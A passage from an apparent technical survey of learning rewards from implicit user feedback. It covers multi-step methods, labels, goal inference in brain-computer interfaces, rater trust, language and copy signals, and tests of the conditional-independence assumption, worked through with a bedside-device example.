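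The drop in dislikes is weaker evidence than it looks if the dislike button also served as the definitely negative signal, as it did in the simulation. The learner would then have known that dislikes were bad, and we could infer little from fewer dislikes about users who were annoyed but pressed nothing. The results for likes and clicks don't have this weakness. Oddly, the bandit rewarded for clicks got fewer clicks than either policy that was not maximising them.

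It is also unclear whether the test was live. Microsoft Research calls it an experiment deployed in the product, but Maghakian and colleagues describe logged production data, which would make the figures estimates from past traffic. Maghakian and colleagues also say that real users occasionally produce every kind of reaction by accident, so perfect decodability does not hold for this service.

### One reaction after several actions

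A conversation with a chatbot may go through several turns before the user shows whether it helped. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the two-level method to such cases. The learner sees a context, takes H actions that lead it from state to state, and gets one reaction at the end. The reward, again 0 or 1, depends on the context, the final state and the action taken there.

Their version of action conditional independence is that, given the context, the final state and the reward, the reaction does not depend on the last action or the path. The reaction may therefore differ between final states. They also assume perfect decodability in each final state.

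When a task has several steps, the learner can influence which final state it reaches, and this creates a new ambiguity. Suppose the bedside device can now move. On each trip it goes to the kitchen or the linen cupboard, picks one of five things there and brings it to the patient.

- In the kitchen, tea is welcome with probability 0.6, juice and milk with 0.1 each, and coffee and water never.
- In the cupboard there are five identical blankets, each welcome with the same unknown probability c.

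Whichever blanket the patient gets, they blink once 90% of the time and twice 10% of the time. After either reaction, each blanket still has a 0.2 chance of being the one given, so inverse kinematics can't use the reaction to infer the blanket. The chance of a "yes", c, is 0.9 if one blink means "yes" and 0.1 if two blinks do. Both reactions could also mean the same thing, in which case c is 1 if they mean "yes" and 0 if they don't.

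| Reward of every blanket, c | Better trip | Its value | Loss per trip from choosing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kitchen, for tea | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | Kitchen, for tea | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Cupboard | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | Cupboard | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With a single step, none of this would matter, because the device would only choose among five things the person likes equally. Earlier, adding 0.10 to every item's reward on hot afternoons left the best policy unchanged because the device can't choose the hour. It can choose the room, though, so adding an unknown amount to the reward of everything in the cupboard does affect what it should do. Knowing that tea is the best drink doesn't help the device choose a room, because it has to compare tea's reward, 0.6, with c.

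Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows c in advance. They call a final state *homogeneous* if every action in it has expected reward c, and *heterogeneous* if its rewards satisfy the sparsity conditions of the single-step method. They argue that homogeneous states are usually failures, such as when a chatbot can only reply "I don't know", and that the designer can assign these states a reward of 0. In the cupboard example, a reward of 0 would be wrong if the patient loves blankets.

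The assumption is restrictive in two other ways. First, all homogeneous states must share the same c, so the device could not also visit a second cupboard with five equally good pillows of a different value. Second, every final state must be of one kind or the other. A room with one item welcome half the time and four welcome 40% of the time is neither. It is not homogeneous because its rewards differ, and it is not the other kind because its rewards add up to 2.1, so the best one would have to exceed 2.1/2.9 = 0.72 and is only 0.5.

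### Three stages of learning the reward

The learner first works out which final states it can reach. For each final state, it gives itself an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise, and trains a policy on that reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This requires no feedback from anyone, because the learner can observe which state it is in. It then keeps each state that the trained policy reaches in at least a fraction 4ε of episodes, where ε is the accuracy of this stage. No policy could reach a dropped state with probability above 6ε, so ignoring such a state has little effect.

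Next, the learner returns to each state it has kept, chooses its last action at random and records the reaction. From these records it trains a model to guess the last action, as in the single-step method. The guesses now have a second use, which is to tell the two kinds of state apart. In a homogeneous state every action keeps its chance of 1/K. In a heterogeneous state, at least one action's chance differs from 1/K by κ or more, where

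κ = (Kθ − M) / (K(K − M)).

Here M, called α in the single-step method, is an upper limit on the sum of the expected rewards, and θ is a lower limit on the largest of them. For the kitchen, K = 5, M = 0.8 and θ = 0.6, so κ is 2.2/21 = 0.105. An unwelcome drink determines this value, because it lowers the chance of tea from 0.2 to 0.4/4.2 = 0.095.

Finally, the learner sets its reward estimate to c if all the chances are within κ/2 of 1/K, and to the value of the ramp described in the previous section if any of them is at least κ away. In between, it mixes the two, giving the ramp more weight as the distance grows, so that a small error in the chances never causes a jump in the estimate. In the kitchen, the estimate is 0.6 for tea, which is correct, and 0 for the other drinks. In the cupboard, it is whatever value of c the designer supplied.

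The learner can use these estimates in place of the missing rewards to look for a good policy. It counts how often each action leads from one state to another and, in each episode, favours the actions that look best while still trying others.

### Why the bound is T^(3/4)

The regret over T episodes grows at most roughly like T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) for a single step. If the learner collects N reactions in each state, the regret has four main parts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

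- Learning to reach the states takes 1/ε² episodes.
- Collecting the reactions takes N/ε episodes, because the learner may reach a state only once in 1/ε attempts.
- Ignoring the hard-to-reach states costs Tε.
- The remaining errors in the reward estimate cost T/√N.

With N = √T and ε = T^(−1/4), the last three terms are all T^(3/4) and the first is only √T. Over a million episodes, the learner would collect about 1,000 reactions in each state, and its average loss would be about 0.03 per episode, compared with 0.01 at the single-step rate. The bound also depends on constants such as κ. It gets worse as κ shrinks, because a state whose actions are nearly equal is hard to tell from a homogeneous one.

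Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier bound of this kind for problems with several steps and feedback that varies between people. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

### A synthetic task and booking dialogues

The synthetic task has three steps and five actions. The learner starts in a good state. At each of the first two steps, one action keeps it in a good state with probability 0.9, and the other four send it to a bad state with probability 0.9. It can't return from a bad state. At the last step, the right action in the good state earns a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, while the bad state always earns 0. The best policy is therefore worth 0.9³ = 0.729. In 70% of episodes the feedback equals the reward, and in the other 30% it is the opposite. The learner can tell the two kinds of episode apart from the context, but not how feedback relates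 to reward in each.

After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average reward was close to 0.70, compared with about 0.02 for acting at random. A learner that always took the feedback at face value could earn at most about 0.51, because it would head for the bad state in 30% of episodes.

The 40,000 episodes don't include the stages before policy learning, which took at least another 20,000. The designer also gave the learner the correct value of c, which was 0. If the designer had mistakenly set c to 1, the learner would have rated the bad state above anything available in the good state, and would have earned almost no reward.

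The other test used about 3,700 dialogues for booking restaurants and cinema tickets. The learner first chose one of three clarifying questions and then one of five bookings. The right question and the right booking came from existing datasets, and a language model generated the wrong ones. The model also simulated the user, answering the question and giving a satisfied or dissatisfied comment at the end. The average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1.

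This is a good result, but it tests only part of the method. The state was the whole dialogue so far, which made it infeasible to learn how to reach each state. The researchers instead made random choices on the first 500 requests, then learned the policy on the other 3,200. The theorem also assumes that the context doesn't affect how one state leads to the next, but here the context was the original request, and the user's answer depended on it.

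The comments were probably easier to interpret than real ones. The printed instructions for writing them state only whether the user was satisfied and why in general terms, without the details of the booking. A comment written from them can't reveal which wrong booking the learner made, so action conditional independence holds almost by design. As in the earlier chatbot experiment, a language model interpreted the comments, so the learner didn't start from scratch. The model's instructions even included the question of whether the feedback was "consistent with this final action".

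## Other facts that fix the sign: labels, known goals, reliable raters and language

The learners described so far distinguish the reward from its opposite using either a known fact about how often some policy succeeds or a signal that never follows approval, such as a dislike. A designer who has neither may instead know the true reward in a few rounds, the goals a person might have, how many raters are reliable, or what ordinary words mean.

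### A few observed rewards

Suppose the device has sorted its films into raised hands and tapping fingers, and in a few rounds a nurse finds out for certain whether the patient wanted what the device offered. Each of these rounds gives the device a *label*.

In the mid-1990s, Castelli and Cover worked out how much labels are worth compared with unlabelled examples. Their learner knows what the examples in each of two classes look like, but not which class is which or how common each one is. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the theorem. With u unlabelled and l labelled examples, the learner's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable one by roughly

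1/u + e^(−D·l), where D = −ln(2√(η(1 − η)) · Σ √(p₁(y) · p₀(y))).

For the device, η is the share of offers that are welcome. The sum is over all possible feedback, and it equals 1 if welcome and unwelcome offers produce the same gestures and 0 if they never produce the same one. With random offers to the original patient, η is 0.3 and the sum is √(0.9 × 0.2) + √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.71. D is then 0.43, so each label shrinks the second term by about a third. Ignoring constants, the second term after 32 labels is as small as the first term after a million films.

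Labels are so effective here because they are needed only to settle whether a raised hand means "yes" or "no". The simplest way to use them is a majority vote. A label supports the wrong answer if the patient made the wrong gesture or the nurse was mistaken. If only the patient makes mistakes, this happens in 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 17% of random rounds, and nine labels are enough for 99% confidence.

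The table gives the total number of labels needed for a 99% chance that every sign is right, if the errors are independent and the designer divides the labels equally between the signs.

| Labels that point the wrong way | One sign | Four signs, one per item | 100 signs, one per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 10% | 5 | 36 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 13 | 76 | 3,100 |
| 30% | 31 | 180 | 7,900 |

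The total number of labels increases from left to right mostly because there are more signs to fix. With 10% errors, the number of labels needed per sign rises only from 5 to 9 and then 13.

If the labels come from random patients, some patients get several before others get any. Being 99% sure of reaching all 100 patients then takes about 920 labels instead of 100, even if every label is correct. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) studies the related task of matching K groups of examples to K classes, which a device faces when rewards have more than two levels. The paper's bound on the number of labels grows like K log K.

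A few labels can't correct a bad grouping. Sinha and Belkin analyse a learner whose model of the two classes is slightly wrong. A few labels quickly reduce its excess error to about the size of the model's own error. After that, the excess shrinks only in proportion to 1/√l, where l is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If the device has sorted its films by the movement of a curtain, the mistake will at least show up in the labels, because offers will be welcome equally often in both groups.

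As before, the nurse has to judge by something other than the gesture, such as how eagerly the patient drinks the water.

### Goals from a known list

Some interfaces need no labels because the user's goal must be one of a limited number. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) describes a vault that opens with a four-digit code. For each digit of the code, the screen colours some numbers yellow and the others grey, and the user presses a button to report the colour of the right number. The buttons are blank, and the user decides privately which ones mean yellow. The vault has to work out both the code and the meaning of the buttons.

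1. For each candidate number, the vault supposes that this is the one the user has in mind. It then labels every past button press with the colour that number had at the time.
2. It checks how consistent each set of labels is. For buttons, this means checking whether the same button always gets the same colour. For speech or brain signals, it means training a classifier on the labels and testing how well it predicts them.
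3. The candidate with the most consistent labels wins, and its labels also show what the signals mean.

In the following example, the user is thinking of 3, and uses the left button for grey and the right one for yellow.

| Round | Button pressed | Colour of 1 | Colour of 2 | Colour of 3 | Colour of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Yellow | Yellow | Grey | Yellow |
| 2 | Right | Yellow | Grey | Yellow | Grey |
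| 3 | Right | Grey | Yellow | Yellow | Grey |
| 4 | Right | Grey | Grey | Yellow | Yellow |

After three rounds, the vault can rule out 1 and 2, because each would give the right button two different colours. But 3 and 4 have had opposite colours every time, so either the user is thinking of 3 and the right button means yellow, or the user is thinking of 4 and it means grey. The fourth round gives 3 and 4 the same colour. The user's press then shows that the number is 3, because if it were 4, the right button would have meant both grey and yellow.

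The method works when the list of goals doesn't contain opposites. Suppose the patient at the bedside wants exactly one of the four items all afternoon. The opposite of "only water" is "everything except water", which isn't on the list. But if there are only two items, "only water" and "only music" are opposites, and the device can't tell them apart however long it watches.

Grizou and colleagues (2014) illustrate the problem with an agent in a T-shaped corridor whose user wants it to reach one end of the crossbar. Along the crossbar, every move that is right for one goal is wrong for the other, so the two sets of labels are opposites and equally consistent. In the trunk, every move gets the same label under both goals. An agent that already understood the user's signals would only need to move along the crossbar, but one that doesn't must also move up and down the trunk to learn which signals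 mean "correct". In their simulations on a grid with 25 possible goals, an agent that always headed for the most likely goal rarely gathered enough evidence to identify the right one.

In their test with eight live users, Iturrate and colleagues also used the power of the brain signals to choose between labels. The brain's response to an error has, on average, more power than its response to a correct move, so when two sets of labels were mirror images, the algorithm favoured the one in which the "error" signals were stronger. This rule would fail for a user with the opposite pattern.

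The test also shows the disadvantage of starting without calibration. The table compares this approach with a simulation of ordinary calibration on the same recordings, with 500 steps for each.

| | Steps to first target | Correct targets | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 165 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Standard calibration, simulated | 306 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The users reached more targets without calibration, but about 18% of the targets were wrong, compared with 2% or 3% in the simulation. Each error also does lasting damage, because the algorithm relabels its past signals to fit the wrong target. Even so, at least 90% of each user's final labels were right. The method also assumes that the user doesn't switch targets on the way.

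The set of goals can also be continuous. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) used a space of artificial faces. Twenty-nine people each kept a face in mind while other faces flashed on a screen, and the researchers recorded their EEG. For any candidate face, the algorithm computes each displayed face's distance from it and trains a linear model to predict these distances from the EEG. It then repeats the training with shuffled data. The best candidate is the one for which the real data improve the predictions most over the shuffled data.

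On average, the true face ranked between sixth and seventh among 60 candidates. A search through a simplified space of faces did better and ended so close to the target that people in a separate test couldn't have told the two faces apart.

Mirror images are also possible here. If all the displayed faces lay on a straight line between face A and face B, the distance to B would be a constant minus the distance to A. A linear model can predict either distance equally well, so A and B would get the same score. The people in the study saw faces along a single path from each target, but for the tests the researchers replaced these with new faces at the same distances from a target in varied directions, which should remove most such ties. However, this paired each brain response with a face the person had never seen. The researchers therefore treated the response as depending only on the distance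 from the target, which would be an assumption in real use. Grizou and colleagues have not yet tested the method live.

### More reliable raters than reversed ones

Sometimes a learner knows what ratings are supposed to mean but not which raters to believe. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study raters who compare two recordings of a simulated robot and pick the better one. Some raters are reliable, some choose at random, and some consistently choose the worse recording. The model gives rater k a trust value α_k and assumes that

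P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ(α_k · (R_i − R_j)).

R_i is the total reward in recording i, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A rater with negative trust tends to prefer the recording with less reward. If we flip the sign of every reward and every trust value, their products stay the same, so all the probabilities do too. This is the same sign symmetry as before, with trust in place of the decoder.

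Hosseini and colleagues prove that only the sign, a scale and an offset remain unknown if two conditions hold. First, the comparisons must link all the recordings into one network. Second, the raters with non-zero trust must form one network, in which two raters are linked if they have compared the same pair of recordings and those recordings have different rewards.

1. Suppose that R′ and α′ produce the same probabilities as R and α. Then α′_k · (R′_i − R′_j) = α_k · (R_i − R_j) for every pair that rater k compared.
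2. If raters k and m both compared a pair with different rewards, it follows that α_k/α′_k = α_m/α′_m. Because the raters are linked, this ratio is the same for all of them. Call it a.
3. The difference R′_i − R′_j is therefore a · (R_i − R_j) for every compared pair. Because the recordings are linked, R′ = a · R + b for all of them.

Fixing the largest trust value at 1 or −1 leaves only a = 1 or a = −1. Hosseini and colleagues choose between these by assuming that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones.

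Their algorithm builds this assumption into its starting values. It starts with a reward of zero for every recording and equal trust in every rater, so each rater has equal influence on the first update. With three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the reward moves in the right direction. Trust in the reversed rater then becomes negative, and the algorithm learns from that rater's choices by inverting them.

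The next table shows how often the learned reward had the right sign in 200 simulated runs.

| Raters | Large random starting rewards | Starting rewards of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

Hosseini and colleagues explain the middle column by noting that large random starting rewards point in an arbitrary direction before any ratings are used. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, not 18% or 36%. The last row is the same problem as the second with the reward reversed, so its 62.5% suggests that most failures in the second row were complete reversals. Large starting values seem to favour the minority, for reasons the explanation doesn't cover. Smaller random values, about the size an ordinary neural network starts with, gave the right sign in at least 92% of runs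 whenever most raters were reliable.

In further simulations with ten raters, starting from zero gave the right sign about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. Raters who chose at random had little effect, except when the other two groups were nearly equal in size.

The method also helped simulated robots learn. With three reliable raters and one reversed rater, a robot arm succeeded at a sweeping task about 85% of the time, while a standard method that trusts all raters equally stayed near zero. A reversed rater can even be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with two reliable raters and 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random raters with a reversed one raised the average score from 263 to 533. (The theorem doesn't cover the robot experiments, because no two raters compared the same pair. The raters were linked only by the neural network that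 estimated the reward for all of them.)

The assumption that most raters are reliable is plausible when raters make mistakes independently. If each has a 20% chance of being reversed, 13 raters are enough for 99% confidence that most are reliable, as the table of labels shows. The assumption is much less safe when raters share a cause of error. For example, if a form swaps the "better" and "worse" buttons, adding more raters doesn't help, because the form reverses all their labels.

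The raters must also want the same thing. Suppose most patients on a ward like music at night and one hates it. If the device is designed to learn a single reward for everyone, it will treat this patient's gestures as reversed and count every objection to music as a request for more. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method could override legitimate minority views in this way.

### Words that already have a meaning

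Most people write "thanks, that worked" when something has worked. A language model has learned this from other people's writing, so it can serve as a reward decoder whose sign is already fixed. The experiments with chatbot answers and booking dialogues both relied on this.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume such knowledge in *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*. Their learner considers a set of hypotheses, each assigning a reward to every action. It never observes the reward, but it has a *verifier* that checks whether feedback is consistent with a hypothesis. For example, the reply "that's the wrong year" is inconsistent with every hypothesis under which the answer was correct. They prove that with such a verifier, the regret grows more slowly than T. In some problems, learning from text is exponentially faster than learning from a reward, because a reply can explain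 what was wrong.

At the bedside, the verifier would have to tell whether a raised hand is consistent with the person wanting the glass of water, which is what the device is trying to learn. The guarantee therefore depends on the verifier interpreting the person's feedback correctly. A verifier that mistook complaints for praise would discard the correct hypothesis and might keep its opposite.

Some kinds of misunderstanding do more harm than others. In one example, three people use a chatbot, and a decoder scores each reply 1 if it contains praise and 0 otherwise.

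| User | Praise after good answers | Praise after bad answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-spoken | 80% | 5% | +75 points |
| Polite | 95% | 75% | +20 points |
| Sarcastic | 30% | 60% | −30 points |

The polite user thanks the chatbot for almost everything, so a single "thanks" means little. But this user still gives thanks more often after good answers than after bad ones, so with enough replies the learner will rank the answers correctly. The sarcastic user moves on without comment after most good answers and writes "brilliant, wrong again" after bad ones. If the decoder misses the sarcasm, the learner will end up giving this user bad answers.

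More replies can't correct this, because a habit produces the same error every time. In the table of labels, 31 labels were enough even if 30% of them were wrong, but only because the errors were independent.

A good language model may well recognise "brilliant, wrong again" as a complaint, because it was trained on many similar remarks. Its training helps much less when the convention is private. In Grizou's early robot experiments, for example, one person said "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect. The ordinary meanings of those words don't indicate which is which, so a list of possible goals is more useful here than knowledge of English.

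### Users who only copy the answer

Many chatbot users give no written feedback, but they might copy an answer they can use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from such actions in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume that a user copies an answer exactly when the user likes it and is inclined to act. A copy therefore always means approval, which fixes the sign. If there is no copy, the user may have disliked the answer or may not have been inclined to act.

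Simply counting copies can rank answers in the wrong order.

| Answer | Users who like it | Users inclined to copy | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Friendly conversation | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Their method trains two models, one to estimate the chance that the user likes an answer and one to estimate the chance that the user is inclined to act. It uses both to interpret each answer the user didn't copy. With the figures above, users leave 91 of every 100 friendly conversations uncopied, and they like 81 of those 91. The method therefore treats an uncopied conversation of this kind as 89% likely to be good.

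Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the probabilities come from the two models that the method is still training, and the data determine only the product of the two chances. If users liked the factual answer 80% of the time and were inclined to copy it 50% of the time, they would still copy it 40% of the time. The assumption about copies therefore replaces the sign symmetry with a new one. Exchanging the two chances for every answer leaves the distribution of copies unchanged, so we can't tell from the copies which model has learned what people like.

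The experiments used three datasets in which people or AI systems had already rated the answers. The researchers simulated the copying, trained on the copies and compared the results with the true ratings. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that each method explained.

| Dataset | Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | Best other method | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
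| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

The method beats the simplest approach by a large margin and the best alternative by 3 or 4 percentage points. However, the simulated users' inclination to act depended on the rating itself. Real users may copy an answer because it contains code or is short, or because they need it for a report. Some copy a wrong answer to show a colleague the mistake, and the method would count that as approval.

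## Noise, hidden dependence and what can be checked

Every method described so far assumes something about how people's reactions arise. A designer can't check this assumption directly without seeing the reward, but some violations show up in the feedback.

### Three offers on one line

Under full conditional independence, the same two distributions of feedback apply everywhere, p₁ after a reward of 1 and p₀ after a reward of 0:

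P(y | x, a) = R(x, a) · p₁(y) + (1 − R(x, a)) · p₀(y).

Each context-action pair corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the possible reactions. All these points lie on the line segment from p₀ to p₁, and R(x, a) gives the position along it. Any three of them must therefore be collinear.

If the patient can only raise her hand or tap her fingers, the test always passes, because a single number describes each point and any three such points lie on a line. Suppose the camera can also detect when she lies still. After a welcome offer, she raises her hand 90% of the time and lies still 10%. After an unwelcome one, she raises her hand 20% of the time, taps her fingers 60% and lies still 20%.

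| Offer, hot afternoon | Welcome | Raised hand | Tapping | Lying still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 80% | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Music | 30% | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| Blanket | 10% | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Music, if she likes to conduct | 30% | 44% | 42% | 14% |

Going from the blanket to water raises the figure for raised hands by 49 percentage points and lowers tapping by 42 and lying still by 7. Going from the blanket to music changes them by +14, −12 and −2, which is two sevenths of the first change in every column. The last row describes a patient who always raises her hand when music is welcome. For her, the same move from blanket to music gives +17, −12 and −5, or 35%, 29% and 71% of the first change. No single position on the line fits all three, so full conditional independence is false for her.

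Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014) derived this comparison of ratios in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, for economic data in which a hidden type or state drives the outcome. In *Inference on Two-Component Mixtures under Tail Restrictions*, Jochmans, Henry and Salanié (2021) point out that two observed distributions can be enough to identify such a model under further conditions, but that testing it requires a third.

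The test needs far more data than the learning does. The device would need about 2,200 films of each of the three offers to have an 80% chance of detecting the conducting patient at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 35 of each to have the same chance, at the same level, of showing that she raises her hand more often for water than for music.

Under the weaker assumptions, there are more lines, with fewer points on each. If the feedback contains the action, p₁ and p₀ become p₁(y | a) and p₀(y | a), which gives one segment per action. If the feedback differs from person to person, p₁ and p₀ become p₁(y | x) and p₀(y | x), which gives one segment per context.

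| Assumption | Segments at the bedside | Points on each | Testable with three reactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conditional independence | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Context conditional independence | 4, one per item | 2 | No, it needs a third time of day |
| Action conditional independence | 2, one per time of day | 4 | Yes |

A real device may never encounter exactly the same context twice. Jochmans and colleagues show that grouping contexts preserves the straight line as long as p₁ and p₀ don't depend on the context. The device can therefore group similar afternoons under either of the first two assumptions. Under the third, grouping people who react differently mixes points from different segments. This makes the test hardest to apply to recommender systems, which have only a few observations of each person.

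A failed test doesn't show what went wrong. The conducting patient's gesture may depend on the item, or music may sometimes delight her, which would be a third level of reward. With three levels, the points can fill a triangle instead of a line, and with four, a tetrahedron. Henry and colleagues suggest increasing the number of hidden values until the model fits. But with only three possible reactions, three levels fit any data, so a designer who suspects a third level needs at least four reactions and four offers to test it.

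### What the line test can't settle

If all the points lie on one line, some world that satisfies full conditional independence fits them, because we can take the two outermost points as p₀ and p₁ and write every other point as a mixture of them. Collinearity is therefore the only testable consequence of this assumption, even with unlimited data.

The feedback doesn't reveal the sign, because a segment looks the same from either end. A designer who knows an upper limit on the baseline's value, V(π_bad), can still do one check. Xie and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a reversed decoder never gives J a value above V(π_bad), so a measured J that exceeds the limit by more than the statistical error shows that the decoder is the right way round. This check is easy in the digit task, where J can reach 0.9 and the limit is 0.1. At the bedside, J is 0.315 and the limit is 0.3, so the device would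 need very precise estimates.

The ends of the segment are uncertain too. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) studies two sets of examples that each contain some of the other class. It extends the line through the two observed distributions in both directions until some outcome's probability reaches zero at each end, and calls the resulting pair *maximally denoised*. Such a pair exists for any two different distributions, so no data can refute the assumption that this pair is the true one.

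For the patient with three reactions, the segment can't extend beyond p₁ because tapping already has probability zero there. At the other end, it can extend until raised hands have probability zero, leaving 77% tapping and 23% lying still. With these endpoints, water would be welcome 84% of the time instead of 80%, music 46% instead of 30%, and the blanket 30% instead of 10%.

Perfect decodability is a stronger assumption, because it requires p₁ and p₀ to have no reaction in common. Checking for collinearity doesn't test it, but a separate comparison sometimes can. If an exact decoder exists, the reactions fall into two groups, and the proportions within each group are the same for every offer. After water, lying still is as common as tapping, but after the blanket it is only about a third as common, so the two can't be in the same group. Lying still can't be in the same group as raised hands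 either, because it becomes rarer as they become more common, so no exact decoder exists for these films.

Passing that comparison proves little. If the camera recorded only raised hands and tapping, each group would contain a single reaction. The proportions could then not vary, so the films would always be consistent with exact gestures.

The test also misses dependence on the action that moves a point along the line instead of off it. Suppose the patient is often busy reaching for the cup when an offer of water is welcome, so she reacts to three quarters of these offers just as she does to unwelcome ones. Water is welcome 80% of the time but then looks welcome only 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the time. Its point is still on the segment, but below music's at 30%, so the device would rank the two in the wrong order.

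### A hidden cause that is not the reward

The learner looks for a hidden two-valued cause that connects its actions to the feedback, and treats that cause as the reward. The mathematics doesn't require this cause to be satisfaction, so if something else about the offers drives the reactions, the learner will maximise that instead.

Surprise is a plausible candidate, since the brain signals in the early experiments were responses to unexpected events. Suppose the patient's eyes widen after 95% of surprising offers and 5% of others, whether or not she wants the item.

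| Offer | Surprising, hot afternoon | Welcome, hot afternoon | Surprising, night | Welcome, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 10% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Music | 20% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Blanket | 80% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Lamp | 30% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Full conditional independence holds exactly with surprise in place of the reward, so the films pass the collinearity test. The facts that usually settle the sign don't help, because they hold for surprise too. Random offers are surprising 31% of the time, which is closer to the rate for the least surprising policy (10%) than to the rate for the most surprising one (75%). The probabilities of surprise also add up to less than 2 in both contexts, as the probabilities of a welcome do.

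The device therefore learns to offer blankets on hot afternoons and music at night. The patient welcomes 10% of these offers, compared with 30% of random ones. For this policy J is 0.9 × (0.75 − 0.31) = 0.39, above the limit of 0.3, so the decoder would pass the check on J even though it has nothing to do with what she wants.

Adding a better signal isn't always enough. Suppose the camera films her hand as well as her eyes, and the device considers one decoder for each, along with their opposites. The hand decoder reaches 0.315 and the eye decoder 0.39, so the device chooses the eye decoder, which reads surprise, because surprise is easier to read. With two causes, the points generally don't fall on the line, so a designer who ran the test would at least learn that the model was wrong.

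The method's theorems exclude this case because they assume that, given the reward, the feedback is independent of the action, and here it isn't. But the designer has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the person and the signal. Xie and colleagues consider it reasonable for a smart speaker that hears its owner's private words of approval, but not for raw EEG.

A better answer is to check a few rounds by other means. Only about one in five of the offers that made the patient's eyes widen was welcome, so a nurse who looked into twenty of the device's supposed successes would find about four real ones and see the mistake. Knowing how often random offers fail can't reveal it, because surprise can be just as rare as satisfaction.

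The designer could also offer the same item many times in a row. Surprise should fade quickly, while a thirsty patient should keep wanting water for at least a few sips. The result would only be suggestive, because wants fade too.

The recommender that learned to provoke dislikes is an actual case of this danger. It identified a real two-valued cause, whether or not the user had a strong feeling, positive or negative, and treated strong feeling as approval.

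### Learning a decoder by removing dependence

Real feedback is also noisy. To handle this, Hu and colleagues proposed *Variational Information-based IGL* (VI-IGL) in 2024, which turns the independence assumption into a training objective. The method uses *mutual information*, I(U; V), which measures how much can be learned about U from V and is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Let R_ψ be the reward that the decoder ψ assigns to a round, drawn at random with the probability the decoder gives. VI-IGL looks for the decoder that minimises

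I(Y; X, A | R_ψ) − β · I(X, A; R_ψ).

The first term measures how much information the feedback still gives about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. Under full conditional independence, this term would be zero for the true reward. The second term, weighted by β, favours decoded rewards that depend on the context and action.

Hu and colleagues explain the need for the second term with an identity:

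I(Y; X, A | R_ψ) = I(Y; R_ψ | X, A) − I(Y; R_ψ) + I(Y; X, A).

The last part doesn't depend on the decoder. A learner that minimises only the left-hand side can therefore lower it by making I(Y; R_ψ) large, that is, by tying the decoded reward closely to details of the feedback, including noise. Noise carries little information about the context and the action, so a decoder that follows it scores badly on the second term.

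For a decoder that sees only the feedback, the first term can reach zero only if the decoder sorts the reactions into two groups with fixed proportions inside each, which is the pattern an exact decoder would produce. This is always possible with two gestures but impossible with the patient's three reactions, even though her feedback satisfies full conditional independence. Hu and colleagues' proof that the second term does no harm assumes that a decoder with a first term of zero exists, so it doesn't cover the kind of noise that makes the reward ambiguous.

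Their bound on the amount of data has a similar gap. It requires every decoder output to lie between c and 1 − c for some c above zero, which excludes exact decoders. The bound grows like 1/c² as c shrinks, and it controls the error in the objective rather than the loss of reward.

Nobody can compute the mutual information between pictures directly, so VI-IGL estimates it with extra neural networks. The method relies on the fact that

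I(U; V) = 1 + max over T of (E[T(u, v)] over real pairs − E[e^T(u, v)] over shuffled pairs).

(The paper's version omits the 1, but this doesn't change which decoder is best.) The network T learns to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. The more the two variables depend on each other, the better it can tell the pairs apart.

Training involves three networks.

1. One network estimates the first term. It compares real rounds with artificial ones, which combine the context and action of one round with the feedback of another that has the same decoded reward.
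2. A second network estimates the second term by shuffling the decoded rewards.
3. The decoder then changes so as to lower the whole objective, and the cycle repeats.

This is a *min–max* problem, because the first network is trained to maximize its estimate of the remaining dependence while the decoder is trained to minimize it. After training, an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm learns a policy from the decoded rewards.

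Swapping the names of the two rewards does not change any mutual information, so ψ and 1 − ψ always have the same score. The implementation chooses the sign afterwards by requiring, as described earlier, that the data-collecting policy have a decoded value below one half. The simpler of the paper's two printed algorithms omits this step, so following it literally could produce a reversed decoder.

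Hu and colleagues tested the method on the 2021 digit task, replacing some feedback pictures with noise. The feedback was either the letters described earlier, which depended only on the reward, or digits that also depended on the guess, the true label or both. The table gives average accuracy over 16 runs.

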